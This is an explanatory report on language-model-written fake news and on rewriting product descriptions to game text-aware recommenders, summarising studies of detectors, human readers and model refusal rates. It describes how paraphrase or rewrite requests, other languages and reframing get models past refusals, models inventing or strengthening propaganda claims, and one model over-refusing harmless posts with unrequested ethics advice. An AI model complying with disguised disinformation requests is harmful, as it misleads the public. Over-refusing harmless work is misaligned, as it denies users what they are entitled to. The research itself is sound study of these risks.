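# Fake News and Recommender Attacks Written by Language Models: Why the Text Is Plausible and Misleading

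## What are these attacks, and what do they have to deceive?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word, which lets it write or rewrite text on request. News agencies use LLMs to draft articles, and sellers can use them to describe goods. In the attacks described here, someone uses an LLM to write text that fits its setting, such as a news site, a shop's catalogue or a page of customer reviews, but misleads its reader. The reader is sometimes a person, but often another program that either filters out falsehoods or decides what people see.

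Research on machine-written fake news starts with Grover, a language model that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built only for news and described in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). They trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles from sites that Google News indexes. Given an outlet, a date and a headline, it wrote the body of a story, and could then add an author and a more fitting headline. The data cost about $10,000 to collect and the largest version about $25,000 to train, so a forger needed money and some engineering skill. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) reports that other researchers had by then used GPT-2, a general model from OpenAI, to write fake shopping reviews. Once ChatGPT and its successors were available, a forger no longer had to build anything. In 2024 researchers were using general-purpose models to rewrite product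 descriptions so that they would rank higher in recommendations. For *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl used news written by six off-the-shelf models, three of which anyone can download.

### Three readers

When the target is a person, the attack succeeds if that person believes the text, or trusts it enough to share it or buy something. Researchers rarely observe belief directly, so they ask for ratings instead. Zellers and colleagues had crowd workers rate the trustworthiness of articles from 1 to 3. Articles from known propaganda sites averaged 2.19, and versions that Grover wrote from the same headlines and other details averaged 2.42. The workers were judging whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, so the improvement was largely in style. The ratings don't show whether anyone believed the propaganda.

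An attack succeeds against a detector if the detector lets the text through. A fake-news detector judges whether a text is true, whoever wrote it, while a machine-text detector judges only whether a machine wrote it. Both typically give each text a score and flag those above a threshold, so the attacker only needs to keep the score below it.

A recommender system ranks items such as products or articles for each user, ordinarily without checking whether anything is true. An attack on it therefore succeeds by gaining exposure, which is the share of users whose top recommendations include the item. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, started with items that had almost no chance of being recommended and measured how often these reached a user's top 50. In *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, by Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), the goal is for the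 item to score higher for every user with the new description than with the old one, while the two descriptions stay close in meaning. The attacker is a seller who can edit the words of their own listing but not its price or picture, nor anyone else's listing.

That goal does not require a lie. Every sentence of the new description may be accurate, and the program still makes an error by ranking the item as a better match for users when the item itself has not changed.

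One text usually has to get past more than one reader. A product description has to rank highly and also persuade a shopper, and these aims can conflict. Oh and colleagues give the example of a seller who pads a listing to read "best popular best greatest sunscreen". The superlatives might raise its score, but any shopper would take it for spam. A forged news story may face all three readers, first a filter, then a ranking program and finally a person.

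### Whether a text is false, and whether a machine wrote it

Whether a machine wrote a text and whether the text is false are separate questions, but much research has conflated them. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), which studies social-media posts during disasters, gives examples of the difference. A person can post a false rumour, an AI system can restate an official warning accurately, and a real victim may use an LLM to correct the grammar of a call for help. A platform that blocked all machine text would remove the warning and perhaps the call for help, but let the rumour through.

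The work on Grover shows how fake news came to be confused with machine-written news. Zellers and colleagues described a contest between an adversary, who produces fake stories, and a verifier, who sorts real news from fake. In the experiments, however, the verifier labeled articles "Human" or "Machine". Trained on 5,000 Grover articles, the best detectors built on other models reached 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector built on Grover itself reached 92%.

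Zellers and colleagues suspected that a trace of how Grover picks its words explained much of this. At each step the model ranks the possible next words and, to avoid nonsense, draws only from the most likely ones, whose probabilities add up to, say, 96%. Human writers also use words from the remaining 4%, about once in 25 words by the model's probabilities. The chance that a human article of n words contains none of these less likely words is 0.96ⁿ, which is under 2% at 100 words and almost zero at 500. A Grover article never contains any, whatever its length. A detector that can locate the cutoff therefore has strong evidence that a machine wrote the article, but no evidence about whether the article is true, since the same trace would appear in a Grover report of a real football result. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detectors relied mainly on patterns in the wording and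 that machines can write truthful news too.

A fake-news detector can learn to identify who wrote an article instead of whether it is true. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) separates articles into four classes: real and fake, each written by people or by a machine. In one experiment, every real article in the training data was a machine's paraphrase and every fake one was written by a person. The resulting detector caught only 4.41% of machine-written fakes. Authorship separated the training examples perfectly, and it is easier to learn than truth. When a third of the fake training articles came from a machine, the detector caught 98.04% of machine-written fakes.

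The confusion can carry over into tools for journalists and fact-checkers. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that shows how much of a text a machine probably wrote, as a signal of credibility. Its makers say the signal should cover only malicious text, not machine translation or grammar correction. But the tool grades sentences on a four-level scale from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated", which doesn't measure purpose. Loth and colleagues separated origin from truthfulness more cleanly in their study of human readers, where each participant rated a news fragment on one slider for human or machine origin and on another for legitimate or fake.

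### How a text-aware recommender scores an item

A text-aware recommender ranks items using the wording of their titles or descriptions. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists, so a computer can compare them by calculation. The recommender also turns the user's history into an embedding. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for news. One component turns each story the user has read into an embedding, a second combines these into a single embedding for the user, and a third scores every candidate story against it.

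A toy case with two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the first number stand for hiking and the second for lightness. (Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one has so neat a meaning.) A user who buys light hiking gear has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A boot whose description dwells on its tough sole has (0.6, 0.2). To get the score, multiply the two lists position by position and add up:

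0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60

A rival boot scores 0.75 and takes the place. The seller then has an LLM rewrite the description around long trails and easy carrying, which moves the boot's embedding to (0.7, 0.5):

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86

The boot now ranks first, although neither the boot nor the user has changed. Many systems instead use cosine similarity, which also divides the result by the lengths of the two lists so that only their directions count. The rewrite would still raise the boot's score on that measure, from 0.95 to just under 1.

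Older recommenders can't be attacked through an item's text, because they represent the item only by its ID number and the users who clicked it. They also give each item an embedding, but they learn it from user behaviour, so a seller could rewrite the description without changing the item's score. To promote an item, an attacker has to add fake users who rate or click it, which is called a shilling attack. The earliest work on these attacks that *The Like Trap* (2026) cites is a 2004 paper by Lam and Riedl.

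Fake users can also sway text-based recommenders, but the attack needs many of them. Using a dataset of beauty products, Wang and colleagues judged that an effective attack needed fake accounts amounting to more than 0.1% of all users. On a site with ten million customers, that would be over 10,000 accounts, all of which would have to escape the site's fraud checks. Rewriting one description takes almost no effort, and the seller already has permission to do it. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) combines the two methods by pairing a rewritten title with fabricated user histories.

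Despite this weakness, designers use text mostly because a new item has a description from the start but no clicks to learn from. Engineers call this lack of history the cold-start problem. In an industrial dataset that *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) examines, 56% of the items that users chose in the test data had never appeared as a choice in the training data. The problem is worse for news, since stories go stale before they gather much click history.

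Companies already use recommenders that rely on text. *From Sessions to Serving* (Hu, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes the recommender on the website of Autodesk, a design software company. It represents each item by its title, its description and a few categories such as content type. The engineers switched off the part that learned from item numbers because they found it unnecessary, and they expected the change to help with new items. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an LLM turns both members and posts into embeddings of up to 3,072 numbers, using only text. The system uses cosine similarity to shortlist posts for each member from hundreds of millions, and a new post joins the pool within a minute. In LinkedIn's test, the change raised revenue by 0.8% overall and by 3.29%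 among members with few connections, about whom a click-based system has little data.

An author on LinkedIn controls only part of that text, however. The text that represents a post includes the author's job title and employer and the number of likes so far, and the system drops posts that fail the company's trust checks. Another program then does the final ranking of the shortlist. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that engineers tried an LLM for this step that received every feature as text, but it never outperformed the existing model with real users. They instead chose a system that keeps embeddings tied to item and member numbers, and these embeddings capture who is connected to whom. So a well-worded post might reach the shortlist and get no further. The effect of wording alone depends on the system, and the laboratory recommenders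 in most attack studies rely more on text than LinkedIn's final ranking does.

### Perplexity, recall and false positives

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model; lower means more predictable. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, ask what might follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". "Blue" or "clear" would surprise nobody, and "refrigerator" would. A language model puts a probability on each candidate, and perplexity gathers these probabilities over a whole text. For a text of N words w₁ to w_N, to which the model gives the overall probability P, the formula is:

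perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

If the model assigns the four words "Rain fell all night" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, each given the words before it, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of the reciprocal, 64, which is about 2.8. On average, the model's uncertainty at each step is the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely words. If the last word were "Tuesday", with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be about 6.3.

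Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. The largest Grover had a perplexity of 8.7 on news articles when it also had the headline and other details. Smaller versions of Grover scored more than five points lower on news than GPT-2 models of the same size, which were trained on more mixed text. Perplexity doesn't measure truth, since a fluent false statement can be as predictable as a true one. It is relevant to these attacks because some machine-text detectors rely on it, and because Hu and colleagues found that it is associated with shifts in how recommenders rank real news stories against fake ones.

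The two basic measures of a detector are recall, the share of fakes it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. When fakes are rare, a detector can score respectably on both and still flag mostly genuine articles. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are fake, and that a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 80 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine articles, so 86% of the articles it flags are genuine. Accuracy is also misleading here, because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 99% of the articles.

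Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms, but it also reduces recall, sometimes almost to zero. Zhou and Zhan tested fourteen ready-made configurations of machine-text detectors on short disaster posts, with thresholds set to keep false alarms rare. The best recall was 3.6%. They generated the "fakes" by machine from the facts in real posts, so even a perfect detector would have found machine-written text but no lies.

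## What does a language model change when it rewrites a false story?

A machine-written falsehood may escape notice because of its wording, or because the claim itself is hard to check. To tell these apart, a researcher has to keep the claim the same and vary the wording. Chen and Shu tried this in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023). They had language models rewrite false stories by human writers, then compared how often readers and detectors caught each version. Their main model was the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They also used six open models, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and three from the Vicuna family. The original stories came from three research collections: 270 political stories from PolitiFact, 231 entertainment stories from GossipCop and 86 Covid-19 stories from CoAID.

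### Ways of generating false text

The smallest change is a paraphrase, in which the model restates a false article that the forger supplies. This can hide where the article came from. In a rewrite, the forger also supplies the whole article but asks the model to make it more convincing, in the style of serious news. In an expansion, the forger supplies only the first few sentences and the model makes up the rest.

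A forger can also start from a true report and have the model alter it, for example by adding an unsupported claim or leaving out an important fact. The result can be a mixed-truth story, which combines a few false details with accurate ones. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction when they test seven recent models, asking them either to invent an article on a given topic or to turn a factual article into a misleading one.

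A model can also write false text when no one intends to deceive. When someone asks for a news item without supplying any facts, the model fills in its own names, dates and figures. One ChatGPT article reported that gardening relieves stress, citing a three-year study of over 2,000 people at a Garden Research Institute that the model had made up.

In one rewrite, ChatGPT made a false story about horse meat entering the American food supply look more like news. The original included a joke that readers might soon have to train their taste buds, and it was full of asides such as "Yep, you read that right". ChatGPT replaced the joke with "a potential shift in our culinary landscape" and cut that aside. It also omitted the three states where, according to the original, officials were about to approve slaughterhouses, so a fact-checker had fewer details to verify.

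ChatGPT sometimes changed the claim too. Another original story stated flatly that Barack Obama was planning a coup. In ChatGPT's paraphrase, he had "allegedly been rumored" to be involved in a conspiracy, and its rewrite described "strategic efforts" that worried certain factions. A reader who believes only that the rumour exists is less mistaken than one who believes Obama was planning a coup, and may not be mistaken at all.

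Chen and Shu plotted embeddings of the original stories and ChatGPT's versions to check that the meaning had survived. The two sets of points mostly overlapped, which is good evidence that the new versions covered the same subjects. But it doesn't establish that each version made the same claims as its original, since a word like "allegedly" changes a claim but may barely change the embedding.

### What ten readers caught

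For the human test, Chen and Shu recruited ten people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and didn't require relevant experience. The recruits marked each item as factual or nonfactual, going only by their own impression. The table shows the average share of false items they caught and the share of requests ChatGPT fulfilled in 100 attempts at each kind.

| How the text came about | Caught by readers | Requests ChatGPT fulfilled |
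|---|---|---|
| Human-written original | 40.7% | – |
| Paraphrase | 38.4% | 100% |
| Rewrite to convince | 24.2% | 100% |
| Expansion of the opening | 21.4% | 100% |
| Alteration of a true report | 34.3% | 87% |
| Open request for misinformation | 21.8% | 5% |
| Open request naming a subject and type | 33.2% | 9% |
| Unintended invention | 9.6% | 100% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference. Even if it had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 40.7% and 38.4% would appear by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). Rewriting made a large difference. Nine of the ten readers caught a smaller share of rewrites than of originals, and all ten caught a smaller share of expansions. This suggests that false stories become harder to catch because of the more credible style the forger asks for, and that new wording alone has little effect. Expansions are weaker evidence about style because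 the model also replaced most of the content.

The lowest figure, 9.6% for invented news, is the weakest evidence about the effect of wording. These articles had no human-written counterparts, and the published examples are bland. One is the gardening study, and another reports that quantum computers are speeding up the search for new drugs. Readers have little reason to doubt such stories, and the false details are names and numbers that nobody could check without looking them up.

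### Less suspicion or worse judgment?

Chen and Shu deliberately included only false items in the test so that they could compare one kind of falsehood with another. The test therefore measures how suspicious readers were, not how well they could tell true from false.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that readers flag 41% of false stories in their original wording and 24% of the rewrites. If they also flag 21% of true stories in rough wording and 4% in polished wording, the difference between false and true is 20 points in both styles. Polish has then made readers more trusting of all the stories, but no worse at telling true from false. If they instead flag 4% of true stories in either wording, the difference falls from 37 points to 20, and rewriting has made them worse at telling true from false. Chen and Shu's results fit either case. A test to decide between them would have to include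 true stories in both styles.

The readers also did worse than chance, catching only 40.7% of even the easiest group when coin tosses would have caught half, so they must have called most items factual. Some of them may have read carelessly. One article that ChatGPT wrote on open request claimed that muffins cure all diseases, and the readers caught only a third of the articles in its group.

The study also had only ten readers, although rewriting affected their judgments consistently enough that chance differences between readers are unlikely to explain the effect (p = 0.00009). That calculation ignores error from the choice of stories. The readers judged 100 of the originals but only 50 rewrites, which Chen and Shu sampled so that stories would not repeat. The experiment therefore did not compare the same stories in two wordings. Differences between the stories in each group could explain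 part of the 16-point gap, though they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

### What GPT-4 caught

The test of detectors is stronger on that point, because Chen and Shu ran each detector on every original and on a new version of it. The detectors were language models, which they asked whether a text was true. GPT-4 did best on the political and Covid-19 stories. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's versions that GPT-4 caught. The figures in brackets show the share it caught when Chen and Shu had it reason step by step first.

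| Collection | Original | Paraphrase | Rewrite | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 48.6% (62.6%) | 41.7% (56.0%) | 34.8% (53.6%) | 22.0% (41.6%) |
| CoAID | 52.7% (81.0%) | 47.3% (82.2%) | 46.5% (73.3%) | 27.5% (52.7%) |
| GossipCop | 3.8% (26.3%) | 4.6% (30.0%) | 5.3% (25.0%) | 5.1% (25.7%) |

On the political stories, GPT-4 shows the same order as the human readers, with originals easiest to catch and expansions hardest. On the entertainment stories the gap nearly disappears, partly because GPT-4 caught only 3.8% of the originals, so its detection rate had little room to fall. But that can't be the whole explanation, because with step-by-step reasoning it caught 26.3% of the originals, and its rate on the rewrites was still within about a point of that. Perhaps false celebrity stories already read like ordinary celebrity news, so a model that supplies a credible style adds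 little to them, but more to a crude political hoax.

Detection also depended on which model wrote the paraphrase. GPT-4 caught 41.7% of ChatGPT's plain paraphrases of the political stories but only 13.4% of those by the largest Vicuna model. Vicuna's versions of the entertainment stories were also harder to catch than the originals, while ChatGPT's were not. Nobody had asked Vicuna to make its paraphrases more convincing, but it may have dropped or softened more of the content, which would leave less to identify as false.

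These comparisons didn't include true stories either, so a lower catch rate may again reflect that the detectors label fewer stories as false overall. Newer experiments examine how detectors perform when true and false stories are mixed, and when a single story contains both true and false material.

### Why refusals helped little

ChatGPT's makers had trained it to refuse harmful requests, and it refused more than 90% of the time when Chen and Shu openly asked for misinformation. But it fulfilled every request to paraphrase, rewrite or expand a text they supplied. Chen and Shu attribute this to the requests not containing words such as "misinformation". That can't be the full explanation, because ChatGPT also fulfilled 87% of the requests to alter a true report, and those did contain the word.

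A request to improve an article contains no sign of bad intent, since editors, students and translators make the same request every day. To refuse, the model would have to recognise that the supplied text is false. It can do so with a famous hoax, but it may have no information about last week's events or a small town's politics.

In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) had ten models write six news articles about each of twenty false narratives, 1,200 articles in all. Professional fact-checkers had examined the narratives, which covered subjects from Covid-19 to elections. Members of the research team rated the 840 articles that came from seven of the models. The articles disputed well-known health hoaxes the most, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They more readily supported regional stories, such as the claim that Nigerian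 voters could print their own voting cards, probably because the models' training data held less about those stories.

Vykopal and colleagues gave the model only the title of the narrative for half of the articles, and added a short summary of the supposed facts for the other half. The articles written with the summary supported the falsehood more strongly and disputed it less. The summary also filled gaps in the models' training data. Some of the models had no data on the war in Ukraine, and their articles about it were implausible without the summary. A model is therefore more useful to a forger who supplies a false story than to one who asks it to invent one.

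Some models refused far more often than others. Out of 120 requests each, Falcon refused 35 and attached a disclaimer to 11 articles, while ChatGPT refused 3 and attached a disclaimer to 12. The other five models that people rated, including Vicuna and the largest version of GPT-3, did neither. ChatGPT had refused or added a disclaimer 25 times out of 120 in a trial run in March 2023, but did so only 15 times in the main experiment a few months later.

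Vykopal and colleagues did the rating themselves and did not measure whether the articles would persuade anyone. They did observe that the models supported the narratives with invented names, events and statistics, each of which somebody would have to check. Huang and colleagues later found in tests that having an AI agent fact-check a false article cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it. Some articles attributed their claims to real institutions, and the agent could not settle those claims without an expert or unpublished data.

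*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), a later paper by other researchers, found the same weakness in requests to tailor a falsehood to a particular audience. It reports that models mostly did not refuse requests containing a false narrative, and refused even less often when the request also asked for personalisation. The personalised requests were longer, which may have contributed to the difference.

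### How current models respond

The broadest recent test is *InfoOps Bench*, by Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026). Each week they collect claims that outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states are spreading, and ask models to write social media posts promoting them. They keep only claims that would do serious harm if people believed them, and leave out any that a fact-check has found true. Some of the remaining claims are slanted or unverifiable rather than false, so the test measures help with propaganda more than help with lying.

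Rewriting by a current language model can make a false story milder or worse, depending on the model. In July 2026, the share of responses that kept the claim or made it worse ranged from 9.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral. The share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 44.5%. It wrote a post every time, but in 35.4% of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. The Ministral models strengthened the claim in over 60% of responses, often by adding details. One of them added an accusation about turning pathogens into weapons that was not in the source.

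Of the four kinds of request that Quelle and colleagues tried, models complied least often with requests for a rewrite, whereas ChatGPT had fulfilled every such request in 2023. Developers may have made models more likely to refuse these requests, but the two tests also differed, since one supplied whole articles and the other supplied single claims from active propaganda campaigns.

A cautious model can also fail at harmless requests. When Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about harmless facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in only 70% of cases, while the GPT-5.6 models complied in 95% to 97%. Haiku often failed because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Part of its good score therefore reflects a reluctance to write about politics at all. Newer models are not always stricter. Claude Opus 5 kept or strengthened the propaganda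 claims in 13.2% of its responses, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

Results for Anthropic's models can look contradictory. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election-related prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and 94% of the time in simulated conversations that imitated influence operations step by step. But *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested ten models on writing posts in support of false claims for a simulated social network, and Claude Opus 5 refused only 3 of 540 requests. Eight of the ten models never refused.

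Much of this variation probably comes from how the researchers framed their requests. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four leading models for misleading rhetoric about 80 claims. Average refusal rates differed by only 11 percentage points across claims, but changing the framing of the request could shift a single model's rate by nearly 100 points. Whether the claim was true made hardly any difference. A refusal rate therefore depends partly on the test, and a low rate of compliance with one set of requests is poor evidence of how a model will respond to another.

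Counting refusals can also mislead because a reply can begin with a refusal and still answer the request. In a small trial for *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 8 of 18 requests about disinformation and censorship. One reply first declined to help suppress dissidents, then described how a system for doing so would work.

The language of a request also affects how often a model writes the false article. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected 440 false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, for an article on each claim in eight languages. Llama wrote 68% of the articles when the claim concerned the United States and the request was in English, and over 97% when the request was in Nepali, whatever the region. In a larger test, Llama Guard 3, a separate program that screens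 requests for harm, flagged 42.6% of the requests in English and 9.1% of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

Khan and colleagues also tried searching the web for evidence before the model wrote anything, so that refusal depended on the claim itself. This sharply reduced the number of false articles but also blocked many true ones, because the search often found too little evidence to confirm them, especially in languages with less material online.

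Even a model that refused every request to rewrite a false story would stop only the forgers who used it, and others can choose a more vulnerable one. In tests for NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots*, eight leading models had vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80%. The smallest Ministral model kept or strengthened the propaganda claims in 87.9% of its responses, and it runs on an ordinary laptop, where no company can monitor its use.

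## Why do readers find machine-written falsehoods credible?

A reader can resist a false story written by a language model by noticing that a machine wrote it, judging that it is false, or reading it without changing their mind. These abilities are separate, so a reader may believe a story they recognise as machine-written, or know that its main claim is wrong without knowing who wrote it. A reader can also doubt an article and still become slightly more sympathetic to its point of view.

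### Recognising machine authorship

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions from dating, job and holiday-rental profiles. People had written some of them, and language models from before ChatGPT had written the rest. In the three main experiments, participants identified the author correctly 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Paying them for accuracy made little difference (51.6%), and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right (51.2%).

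The participants agreed with one another more often than they would have by chance, so they must have relied on some of the same cues, and many of those cues were wrong. They took first-person writing and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although machine texts contained them just as often. Long words and unusual word pairs made them suspect a machine, although human writers used these more. Grammatical mistakes made them slightly more suspicious, but these were also more common in the human profiles.

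Nonsense and repetition would have been better cues. Jakesch and colleagues asked another 1,300 people only whether each text seemed nonsensical, ungrammatical or repetitive. They found 12.7% of the machine texts repetitive, compared with 7.1% of the human ones. Labelling a text as machine-written whenever at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive would have been right 58.8% of the time.

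A forger can exploit the cues that readers wrongly rely on. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which profiles people would take for human, then used them to select machine-written ones. Participants judged the selected profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with only 51.7% for profiles that people had written. This didn't require a better language model. The exact cues may not apply to news, where readers don't expect reporters to mention their families. Current models also probably repeat themselves less than those of 2022 did.

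Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on short news texts, most of them written by six language models. On a scale from 0 (certainly a machine) to 1 (certainly a human), the average rating for each model's texts fell between 0.44 and 0.55. Small open models did as well as GPT-4o. Ratings of machine and human texts did not differ reliably (p = 0.38), and Loth and colleagues concluded that people cannot tell the two kinds of text apart.

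The data are too lopsided to support that conclusion. About 98% of the texts came from machines, which leaves roughly 46 judgments of human writing. Loth and colleagues report a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between the two groups, but that figure matches a formula for groups of equal size. With groups of 46 and 2,272, the same test result implies a difference of about 0.13, plus or minus about 0.29. The true difference could be zero or around 0.4, and at 0.4 a reader could pick the machine's text out of a pair about 62% of the time. Loth and colleagues' counts are also inconsistent, because they imply about two judgments per person, but everyone reportedly made at least five and the median was twelve.

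Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Only about a quarter of the participants judged more than 22 texts, so the decline reflects an unusually persistent minority. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), an overview from the same team, reports that fatigue reduced the detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points. The two results are hard to reconcile, because readers who increasingly answer "fake" should catch more fakes and wrongly reject more true stories. The papers' findings on experience also differ. In one, people who said they were familiar with fake news were noticeably more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), and in the other they were more suspicious but hardly any more accurate.

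### Judging whether a story is true

Readers also struggle to judge whether news is true. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, took ten articles from South African news outlets and had GPT-4o write a false version of each in the same tone. In one original, a police commissioner accused a government minister of links to organised crime. The false version kept the accusation but added unnamed insiders who said it was motivated by a personal vendetta. The 89 participants rated all twenty articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The false versions averaged 3.37 and the true articles 3.27.

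A gap of 0.1 could easily be chance with only ten pairs of stories. But readers rated the true articles no higher, even though each reader saw both versions of every story and could have noticed that they conflicted.

The 56 South African participants did better than the others on the true articles and worse on the fakes. Both results follow from their greater trust in news, since they gave all the articles an average rating of 3.45, compared with 3.04 from the other participants. Local knowledge did not let them tell the true articles from the fakes, as they rated the fakes at 3.49 and the true articles at 3.41.

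Suspicious readers make the opposite mistake. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a competition at Penn State University in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* In the first round, 110 people used language models to write 252 fake stories for a top prize of $500. For nearly half of the stories, they gave the model a false statement to expand. They often also asked for a particular style, invented quotations or told the model to make the story more believable. In the second round, 84 other people each judged nine of the fakes and nine real stories without using the internet.

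The judges caught about 60% of the fakes, and so did GPT-4o when Wang and colleagues gave it the same task. GPT-4o correctly identified 68% more real stories than the judges did. Since it can't have scored above 100%, the judges must have recognised fewer than 60% of the real stories. They knew that fakes were present, which probably made them wary, and the organisers had deliberately chosen unusual real stories. Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's advantage to its training on online news. If so, it may have relied on having seen the stories or their background in training, which would not help it with news published later.

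The judges also overlooked an easy clue. All 35 of the real stories in the pool came with a picture, but only 63 of the 252 fakes did. A judge who marked the illustrated stories as real and the rest as fake would have been right about every real story and 75% of the fakes.

### What makes a false story look true

Brashier and Marsh, in *Judging Truth*, review decades of psychological experiments on how people decide whether a statement is true. People start by assuming a statement is true, because most statements they encounter are. They also treat ease of processing as a sign of truth, and they compare the statement with what they remember. These habits usually work, but someone writing false text can exploit all three.

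Psychologists call the ease with which someone takes in a statement **fluency**. *Processing of veracity cues* summarises an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people read true and false statements in either black or yellow ink on white paper. Whether or not the statements were true, people judged the easily legible black ones true more often than chance, but not the yellow ones. Rhyme has a similar effect. Brashier and Marsh report that people find "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more apt than the same saying ending in "unmasks".

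Researchers have studied repetition the most. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies that report inflated effects. At that size, the average repeated statement gets a higher rating than about 64% of new ones. Knowing the facts protects people only partly. In one experiment that Brashier and Marsh describe, people found the claim that Newton proposed the theory of relativity more believable after it was repeated, even if they knew it was wrong.

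A forger with a language model can easily publish one claim in many wordings, so that readers see it repeatedly. It is less certain that smooth prose also makes a whole article more believable, because the classic experiments used single sentences. The fakes in the South African study were slightly harder to read than the originals by a standard readability formula, so ease of reading can't explain why readers trusted them. Fluency isn't always misleading, either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve more credit.

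**The style of a news report.** The most direct evidence is Chen and Shu's small test, in which readers caught fewer false stories after ChatGPT had rewritten them to sound like serious news. In the study by Schlippe and colleagues, participants from outside South Africa cited writing quality more often than any other reason, giving it for 22.1% of their correct judgments and 26.9% of their wrong ones, so it did not help them. Polished writing used to be modest evidence that a professional had worked on a story, but now anyone can produce it with a language model.

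**Specific names and figures.** The South African participants cited specific details more than any other feature to explain their judgements, about as often when they were right (19.4%) as when they were wrong (17.4%). But experiments give little support to the idea that details make a story more believable. Henderson, Vallee-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The effect of concrete wording on truth judgements*, repeated an earlier study which had found that people judge concretely worded trivia to be truer than abstractly worded trivia. With two groups of more than 200 people, they found effects of only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, neither clearly different from zero. At Penn State, people caught 63% of the stories with invented quotations or citations and 68% of those generated from a simple instruction, a gap that chance could explain.

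Readers can miss a false detail when the rest of a statement fits what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer without noticing that it should be Noah. Brashier and Marsh explain that people accept a partial match between a statement and their memory because everyday speech is full of small errors. This makes false details hard to notice when a story mixes them with true ones. The false version of the police story kept the real commissioner, minister and accusation, but its motive, insiders and critics were invented.

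Knowledge helps when a claim contradicts something the reader knows well. People are more likely to reject the claim that the Nile is South America's longest river than the equally false claim that Ojos del Salado is its highest mountain. At Penn State, people detected 67% of the fake stories about local affairs and GPT-4o detected only 29%, probably because it had little information about the area. But the test included only about 24 such stories, and people did no better on them than on stories about several other subjects.

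If readers assume a story is true until something makes them doubt it, a forger can succeed just by removing reasons for doubt. The Penn State results are weak evidence for this. Some forgers edited the model's text by hand to fix unnatural phrases, fake-sounding names and unlikely places. People caught only 5 of the 13 text-only stories edited this way, their lowest rate for any tactic, while GPT-4o caught 10. Thirteen stories are too few to be sure, but removing a giveaway may plausibly help a forger more than adding an impressive quotation.

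Readers may trust a text despite some features they consider warning signs. The South African fakes were more negative in tone than the originals, but readers trusted them no less.

### Does the text change anyone's mind?

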